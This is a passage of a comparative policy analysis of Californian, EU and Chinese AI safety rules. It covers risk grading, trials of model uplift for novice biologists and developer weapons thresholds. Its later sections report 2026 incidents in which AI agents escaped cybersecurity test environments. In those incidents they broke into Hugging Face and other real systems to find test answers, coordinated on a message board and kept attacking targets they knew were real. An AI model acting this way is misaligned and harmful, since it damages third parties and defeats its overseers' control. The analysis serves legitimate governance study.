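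| Supplies of chips and software | Inherent | Probably inherent | Inherent |

Loss of control has changed category more than any other risk. It was first treated as an ethical question about the future, then as an effect on society, and is now treated partly as a technical defect. The last change matters in practice because developers can test for technical defects. They can check before release whether a model disables a shutdown script, but they have no comparable way to test whether AI will one day compete with humanity for power.

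### How the Framework grades risks

Framework 1.0, the first version, didn't grade risks and only proposed grading AI systems in the future. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk and sets different requirements for each level. Framework 1.0 also recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but didn't specify it. California and the EU give exact amounts of training compute for their thresholds.

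Framework 2.0 introduced a grading method in an appendix. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for
- the level of intelligence
- the scale of the application

These determine which of five levels a risk belongs to: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. SESEC gives no figures for deaths, financial losses or users at any level. Two regulators could therefore agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the risk was "considerable" or "major".

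The factors describe the system and its setting more than the harm it might do. A translation app with 200 million users would score high on scale, but low on scenario if most people used it to read menus. An agent that operates the gates of one dam would score low on scale but high on scenario, because a mistake could flood a town. SESEC's summary doesn't explain how to weigh the factors, so it is unclear which system should have the higher grade.

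This method works poorly for weapons risks. A terrorist group needs only one copy of a model and a few private conversations, so the scale may be tiny and the scenario may look like ordinary chatbot use. Only the level of intelligence would clearly raise the grade. The EU Code handles this case better because its tiers for the four named risks depend on what the model can do. The Chinese method works better for a medical chatbot, where the number of patients and the type of advice greatly affect the likely harm.

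It also means that one model can have several grades. A company might use the same model to write advertisements and to approve loans, and the two uses could get different grades. SB 53 and the EU Code require an assessment of the model, whichever products other companies later build with it. TC260's approach leaves more of the work to regulators in sectors such as banking or health. Sheehan and Singer, who describe the system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", note that the drafters asked these regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields.

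More precise rules may come through technical standards. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. It had also just published emergency response guidelines that grade AI security incidents after they happen, but *AI Safety in China* reported that these didn't explicitly address frontier risks.

In 3.0, TC260 keeps the three factors and an appendix on grading principles, and asks for countermeasures that match the grade. China's state broadcaster presented this as one of the main differences from earlier versions. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0 according to Xinhua, described a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators built such a system, a developer would find it harder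 to give its own product a low grade and keep it.

### Which risks come first

The Framework's list includes both extinction and falling birth rates, so it can look as if nobody had decided what was important. The order of entries adds to this impression. In version 1.0, the weapons entry follows one on gambling, drugs and other ordinary crime, and the possibility that AI might seize power comes after its effect on views about education. The grading method applies to particular uses and doesn't rank types of risk either.

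Sheehan and Singer infer the Communist Party's priorities among the nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 from what the government has made compulsory. Control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on labor have played a supplementary role. They don't expect this to change, but interpret Framework 2.0's additions on open models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks before they arrive.

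Binding rules are good evidence of priorities because they take government effort to write and enforce, but they overrepresent older problems. Chinese regulators had supervised online content for years before chatbots existed, so they already had the staff, laws and methods. Nobody yet has an equally tested method for regulating loss of control. The lack of a binding rule on it may therefore mean that officials don't know what to require, rather than that they consider the danger small.

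The wording of 3.0 resembles the binding rules in one respect. TC260 names the output of illegal information as the harm that can result when an attacker tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. An American or European developer would probably think first of weapons or malware. Illegal information can include instructions for weapons, but in China it also includes a good deal of political speech.

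The same document contains signs of a different order. In one of its five principles, TC260 calls runaway behavior by agents a "prominent" risk (突出风险), and loss of control is the only risk named in the principles' titles. This isn't a formal ranking, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every entry has equal weight. The clearest statement of priority is about promoting AI innovation and development, which TC260 calls its "first priority" (第一要务), as it did in similar words in 2024.

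Chinese experts who commented on Framework 2.0 emphasized extreme risks much more than the list does. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered their inclusion one of the most important updates. He wrote that the new version brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, and gave AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to Jiang.

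Hong singles out the extreme risks, while Wang puts human survival beside social stability, as if both were limits that AI must not cross. Wang's version is closer to the Framework and may explain why TC260 can list weapons and views on childbirth together. A government that regards social stability as a condition of its own survival may not see changing views on family and work as minor. Both commentaries also had an official purpose. Wang's appeared on the regulator's website, and Sheehan and Singer, who draw on Hong's explainer, caution that such texts are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

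After 2.0 appeared, another state-affiliated source, a major think tank, took a less dramatic view in an AI safety report. It acknowledged the danger of losing control over AI with general, human-level abilities but, according to *AI Safety in China*, ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. This is direct evidence that Chinese policy advisers rank risks, even though TC260's list is unranked.

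The think tank and Hong can both be right, because Hong is concerned with how bad the outcome would be, while the think tank also considers how soon it is likely to happen. But the think tank's judgment may be out of date. By September 2026, TC260 was listing deception and unauthorized access as flaws of existing models. That same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

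Officials working on compliance still seem to have more immediate concerns. Wang Zhiwei works at a technical center of the internet regulator, and the center helped draft 3.0. He told the state broadcaster that two gaps needed attention. One was in routine professional testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. The other was in coordination on issues that cross regulatory boundaries, such as data security and personal information. He did not mention weapons or human survival, but he was discussing gaps in compliance work, so his answer shows what officials can act on now and not necessarily what they fear most.

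Diplomacy may also explain the language on catastrophe. TC260 publishes the Framework in English as well as Chinese, and 3.0 came out shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington for talks that included AI. Sheehan and Singer considered this explanation for 2.0 and concluded that the main audience was domestic. TC260 had released 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The same reasoning applies to 3.0, which TC260 also launched at the cybersecurity event, although its call for shared norms on catastrophic risks is addressed to other countries too.

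Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of AI without accepting limits on the pace of development. During the visit, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed proposals from American AI leaders to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". This is consistent with the Framework, in which TC260 treats loss of control as a reason for testing, monitoring and emergency switches but keeps development as the first priority. A binding standard with a required test, such as whether a model obeys a shutdown command, would be stronger evidence of a change in priorities than another entry in Framework 4.0.

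## Help with biological and chemical weapons

California, the EU and China all list help with biological and chemical weapons, and they share the concern that a general-purpose model could give people weapons skills they would otherwise lack. Their tests for that help differ, so the same model can pass one and fail another.

### Three tests for the same help

California's test is whether the help amounts to "expert-level assistance", whoever receives it. The EU's test is whether the help significantly lowers barriers, which mainly matters for people who couldn't have built a weapon before, or significantly increases the impact, which can also apply to people who could. China's TC260 is concerned with how far the skill spreads. Framework 1.0 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise non-experts need, and Framework 2.0 warned that the authorities could lose control of weapons knowledge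 and capabilities.

A piano teacher could be judged in the same three ways: by how well she teaches, how much her pupils improve, or how many people in town can now play.

| | California | EU | China (Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as help | Expert-level assistance | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | Spread of knowledge and capabilities |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, and related materials | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles |
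| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None | None |
| Main response | Assess the risk and publish a summary | Assess the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable | Keep sensitive data out of training |

TC260 probably includes missiles because governments already control them alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as a means of delivering those weapons. The addition matters only for missiles with conventional warheads, because all three texts would cover a missile with a chemical warhead anyway.

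Neither SB 53 nor the Code's definition mentions beginners, but much of the debate behind them was about beginners. A California Senate press release on SB 53 quotes Newsom's expert group, which found growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices". Researchers can test whether they do.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

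For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

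The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner, and had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the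 chance of success, to 2.62.

In the DNA task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. This may partly explain the weak result, because a beginner may not recognize such errors or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because keeping cells alive is partly a manual skill that a video can show.

The trial has serious limits:

- Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.
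- Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.
- The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.
- All the tasks were biological. An article in Time points out that chemical weapons require different technical steps from a transmissible virus, so evidence about one says little about the other.

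*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a second study from the same month, found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks that involved no laboratory work. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. The only test on which models made little difference was a set of long virology questions. On several tests, novices with models came close to human experts or beat them.

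No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to be public yet, so it is unclear how much the gap between on-screen and laboratory results has narrowed since.

That gap affects how the three tests apply. Suppose a model gives a beginner an answer as good as a virologist's, and the beginner then lets the cells die. On a literal reading of California's test, the model has provided expert-level assistance, but the test also requires a material contribution to a disaster, and the failed experiment will not make one. Under the EU's test, the model has hardly lowered the barrier for this person. In Framework 2.0, TC260 was concerned that extremists could *learn* how to design and make a weapon, so the beginner's new knowledge falls within that concern even though the experiment failed.

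### How Anthropic judged its own models

SB 53 and the Code leave developers to turn such wording into testable thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose absence is the main obstacle to developing *new* weapons.

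Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model on September 1, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The summary states the CB-1 finding firmly, but the detailed section describes it as difficult to make with full confidence and as a conservative choice carried over from earlier models.

This is compatible with the novice trial. Hong and colleagues couldn't show that models helped people finish the work, but Anthropic was assessing a much newer model and couldn't rule out that it would help. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several other developers recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices build such weapons.

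The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from people who already have expertise. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry work through attack scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed, then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means no more help than a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. No one gave the model a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, while two chemists gave it a 3 and another gave it a 0.

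Anthropic's description of a score of 3 uses the term "expert-level", which California's statute leaves undefined. On this scale, two chemists found expert-level help, a third found none at all, and the typical biologist's score was one step lower than expert level. The scale has no legal force, but the scores show how much a finding under SB 53 could depend on which experts a developer consults. They also show that a developer can treat a model as dangerous in the hands of beginners (CB-1) even when most of its biologists rate the help below expert level.

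A defensive exercise gave a more impressive result. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, five teams is a very small sample, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a working defense.

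Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, was overconfident and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still applied the stricter biological safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same two verdicts and noted that the new model had not improved on several of those weaknesses.

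In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. California and the EU largely leave such changes to the developer, so a model can move from one side of a company's threshold to the other even if neither the model nor the law changes.

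### A model that helps experts more than novices

Suppose a new model helps experts much more than novices. In a trial like the one in Cambridge, it raises the share of novices who finish from 6 percent to 8 percent. It also lets a team of trained biologists finish a year-long project in three months.

Such a model is quite plausible. Anthropic's testers found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Trained scientists may also have bad intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development.

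**In the EU**, a company that has signed the Code must assess CBRN risk for every model, so this model is covered from the start. The gain for beginners is probably too small to be significant, but the gain for experts fits the definition more easily. If the team can now do something more harmful, its potential impact has increased, and if it can do the same thing sooner, a barrier of time and money has fallen.

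The outcome depends on how the developer defines its danger tiers. If every tier describes what a beginner could do with the model, the help for experts may not fall under any of them, and the developer could find the risk acceptable. A tier for trained teams would cover it. The article in Time argues that the whole field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and organized groups. Tiers written only for the lone terrorist would neglect them too.

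**In California**, the developer must first decide whether the model gives expert-level help, which is different from being very helpful to experts. A model that sorts papers and drafts paperwork might save a biologist months without giving advice as good as a colleague's. If its advice is that good, the developer must then consider whether the model could foreseeably and materially contribute to a large enough incident. The developer could argue that a trained team would have succeeded anyway, but a team that finishes nine months sooner may succeed before a police investigation discovers it.

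The small gain for beginners could also count. Two extra successes per hundred attempts matter little if almost nobody tries, but one success with a contagious disease could far exceed the threshold. In either case, the model counts once its developer can foresee a disaster of that size, and the developer must then describe the risk in its published documents.

**In China**, the model fits the wording least well. A small gain for beginners does not "greatly" reduce the expertise they need, and trained biologists already have most of the knowledge whose spread worries TC260. But the Framework sets no threshold that the model must reach before TC260's advice applies. The advice concerns training data, which a developer selects long before anyone can measure whom the finished model helps, so China's guidance would apply earliest of the three.

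The answer changes if the model teaches beginners a great deal but gives experts no help. Such a model fits TC260's description and the EU's test of lower barriers very well. Whether California's rules cover it is doubtful, because good textbook-level teaching may not be expert-level assistance, and the exclusion for public information may also apply.

### Why China starts with the training data

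TC260 has never published a test for how much help with weapons is too much. On September 15, 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry how it assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China took AI's risks seriously, and he pointed to Framework 3.0, published the day before. He didn't describe a method for assessing the risk.

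The structure of TC260's Framework partly explains this. The preface to version 3.0 describes its core logic as classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively. Each class of risk therefore comes with technical countermeasures, which can be as simple as leaving out certain documents. SB 53 and the Code start from the developer's own judgment of a finished model, so the developer must assess the model before anything else can happen.

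TC260 also locates the danger differently, in what the model contains. In 3.0 it says that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data are hidden in a model's parameters, and that an attacker may be able to extract them. That entry is about data leaks, but the same reasoning applies to weapons. If the danger is that the model contains the knowledge, the direct remedy is to keep that knowledge out. Chinese scholars writing about terrorism are also concerned about access to knowledge. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that advanced models are changing how people obtain specialist knowledge, and consider what terrorist groups and international criminal gangs could do with it.

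Another reason is probably that Chinese developers already screen training data for illegal content, so they can also screen it for weapons research with little extra work.

Open models are another reason for filtering, although TC260 doesn't seem to give it in the weapons entries. Anthropic mainly relies on classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who gets an exemption, and quick responses when someone finds a way around the safeguards. All of these depend on the company controlling access to the model. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without such checks. Knowledge that filtering kept out of a model stays missing after download, at least until someone trains the model further or connects it to a search engine.

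The two approaches are compatible. The European Commission's Code lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, so a company could remove the data and then test whether the removal worked. A developer that followed TC260's advice without testing would not know what its model could still do, because the model may be able to reconstruct missing details from general chemistry and biology.

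Filtering has a drawback that assessment does not, because much of the biology it removes is also needed for vaccines and other medicines. Anthropic keeps the knowledge in the model and restricts who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong biological safeguards, and biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos. A developer that filters its training data can't give vaccine researchers this knowledge while withholding it from terrorists, because filtering removes it for all users.

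## AI agents that left their test environments and entered other systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had broken into the computers of unrelated organizations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody intended any harm in these cases, unlike the weapons cases, in which a person sets out to do harm and a model helps.

### The Hugging Face incident

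OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a July test in which models had to exploit software flaws inside an isolated environment. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. The models got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

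The agents were cheating on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. They were supposed to work separately, but used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Most already had the answers but continued because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

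Some agents acknowledged the problem in their written reasoning, which developers can read. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". Another stopped before running unauthorized code, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others declined to take part.

The first message on the board dates from May 12. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant they were. Repairs erased the board, but the agents built another within days of testing resuming. Hugging Face contained the intrusion into its servers and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company traced the intrusion to its own models the next day.

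Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited, consisting of several credentials and some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models it hosts. OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to add that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

An earlier intrusion came to light in September. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without permission in June and opened non-public files, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电. OpenAI notified the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox.

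### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organization. The six runs affected three organizations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

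Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, they did have access. The three models involved then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. The model's reasoning recognized that the company was real, but it continued.
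- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning had considered that this might be the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what people intend. It also stresses that its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models broke through a barrier.

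### Faulty models or careless companies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations group of 40 independent experts, chose the OpenAI case as the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on September 21. The panel's summary of the brief calls the case one of the clearest real-world warnings of one route to loss of control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

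*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treated a company's poor oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. OpenAI's own findings give this objection some support. The safeguards in its public products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, and monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

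But the panel concedes more than its critics suggest. It said in its press release that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that its agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during training, which rewarded them for this. Better safeguards would have contained that tendency but not removed it.

The dispute matters for the legal definitions because a rule about what a model does, such as evading control, fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. A rule based on what people can still do could cover both cases, whoever was at fault.

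### California: a risk without the harm

SB 53 covers risks, so it could apply even though the losses at Hugging Face were small. A developer has to assess whether a similar incident could foreseeably cross the law's threshold.

OpenAI's agents fit two of the statute's pathways. They got around limits their developer had set, which is evasion in the ordinary sense, and they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. Anthropic's models didn't evade any limits, because the connection was open. They might still fit the cyberattack pathway, since nobody was watching the test logs in real time. Anthropic could reply that people had ordered the attack, though only on a fictional target.

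It is harder to show that the harm could have been large enough. If agents had altered a popular model that other companies download from Hugging Face, for example, the damage could plausibly have spread to everyone who used it. Claude's software package spread in a similar way and reached a security company that Claude had not targeted. A court would still have to find that the risk was material, and an agent looking for exam answers usually has no reason to cause damage. However, OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", so it could hardly argue that a worse episode was unforeseeable.

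If the risk counts as catastrophic, OpenAI must cover it in its safety framework and in its regular summaries to the state about models it uses internally. Nobody was hurt, so the incident itself was probably not a critical safety incident, unless the agents' attempts to hide their cheating met the separate test for deceiving a developer. OpenAI may therefore have to assess the risk that the incident revealed without having to report the incident, a gap that Senator Wiener has called a mistake.

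### Europe: two named risks and no figure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they must assess loss of control and cyber offence for every model they release under it. These risks count as systemic without an incident or a minimum number of victims. The 2026 incidents are evidence of how large the risks are.

The Code defines loss of control as losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI could shut its agents down and began doing so on July 19, once it understood what was happening, but it had not been reliably directing them for at least the previous ten days. That probably meets the definition, because the word "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. Anthropic's models mostly did the task they were given, in a setting that Anthropic had described wrongly. Among them, Opus 4.7 comes closest to the definition, because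 it kept attacking a company after recognizing that the company was real.

The entry on cyber offence refers to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in what the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident", while Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. But the entry concerns what a model makes possible, so a developer can't dismiss the risk just because one intrusion was crude.

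If the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches ran from July 20, when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its models, a first report was due by July 25. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Euractiv article that broke the story, notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

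### What the Commission has done

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, after the summer's intrusions, and first used it later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the aim was to learn how the developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model.

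In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

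Location matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The intrusion into the Australian portal may not have had such an impact by itself, but it is evidence of what the same model could do in Europe.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3 percent of annual sales.

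### Does the Act cover research?

The companies' best defense may be Article 2 of the AI Act rather than the definition of systemic risk. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

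The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to assess development risks would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world system. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accident.

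Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. OpenAI's research model was never going on the market, so the exemption fits it well. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI distinguishes it from the "pre-release model", which suggests that it was already on sale. If so, OpenAI would have to argue that the exemption covers further tests of a released product, and the words "before a model goes on the market" count against that argument.

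A broad exemption would leave an odd gap, because developers remove safeguards from their newest models in tests to see the most dangerous behavior. California avoids this gap because its definition expressly includes a developer's "development" and "use" of a model. With a broad exemption in Europe, a similar intrusion could go unreported there because it happened too early, and it could also fall outside California's reporting rules if it did too little damage.

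### China: two boxes of examples

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on September 14, less than two months after the disclosures, and seems to have had them in mind. In a box on unexpected autonomous behavior, TC260 writes that models trying to improve their test scores have used "vulnerabilities or configuration flaws" to break out of isolation and enter real external systems. "Vulnerabilities" fits OpenAI's case and "configuration flaws" fits Anthropic's, though TC260 names neither company and attributes the cases only to industry reports.

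According to the box, such behavior could also defeat safety limits, avoid human intervention and lead to misuse of a system's permissions. TC260 believes this puts at risk people's ability to control a model, interrupt it and trust the tests they give it.

In a second box, on autonomous cyberattacks, TC260 pays more attention to the model's surroundings. It says agents now have permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If limits on a model's behavior, isolation and live monitoring are all too weak, a mistake in its reasoning can turn directly into a real action. TC260's account includes both sides of the argument between the UN panel and its critics, since it lists a badly behaved model and poor supervision as parts of the same failure.

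Neither box sets a minimum amount of harm, and Framework 3.0 has no exemption for research. Its safety guidelines begin with model development. 青州广电 reports that the recommended measures for agents include requiring human approval at key decisions, giving each agent a unique identity and granting it only the permissions its task requires. Human approval might have stopped OpenAI's agents if it had covered every attempt to reach an outside system. Limiting permissions alone wouldn't have stopped them, because they obtained permissions that nobody had given them.

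Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told the broadcaster that good isolation and outside supervision would have prevented most such cases. He wants neutral third parties to monitor companies.

### What "control" means

The three texts all treat loss of control as a danger, but they don't mean quite the same thing by it.

| | California | EU Code | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control? | The developer's or the user's | People's in general | People's in general |
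| Control over what? | Not specified | Directing, modifying or shutting down the model | A model's permissions, resources and obedience; in the long run, AI as a whole |
| Is a brief lapse enough? | Yes, if it could lead to harm above the threshold | Probably, if it shows that control is unreliable | Yes for a technical flaw, no for AI escaping human control |

Suppose a thief stole a model that then followed his instructions perfectly. The theft alone would not meet the EU's definition, because a person could still direct the model and shut it down, even though the developer had lost control of it. California's pathway wouldn't apply either, because the model would not have evaded anyone's control. TC260 lists stolen weights separately, as a weakness of computing facilities.

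The EU's text is clearest about what people must control, but the UN panel's wording fits the Hugging Face incident better. By the panel's definition, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. At OpenAI, constraint failed first. The Code doesn't mention constraint, although a model that ignores its limits is hard to direct. People could have stopped the model throughout, but for weeks nobody with the authority to do so understood that they needed to. TC260's concern about unreliable tests covers part of this problem, since people who misjudge a model won't know when to intervene.

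Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a "rogue" one, which has left its developer's servers and is acting to avoid human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead uses a scale of warning levels, from normal operation to a fundamental breakdown of control, and treats the intrusion as a first indication. A scale suits these events better because OpenAI lost some kinds of control and kept others.

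Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, spends ten minutes in a hospital's network without changing anything, and then stops by itself. In California, the developer would have to consider what the agent could have done to patients in that time. In the EU, the developer would have to consider whether it could have stopped the agent, and the agent's stopping by itself would not show that it could. Under Framework 3.0, the unauthorized entry would already be a defect for the developer to fix.

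## Human-directed cyberattacks that add up

During the tests of summer 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations that no person had chosen as targets. The AI-assisted attacks that increased that autumn were more conventional in that people chose the victims, though models did much of the work. These attacks were many separate break-ins, so whether a rule covers them depends partly on whether it adds separate losses together.

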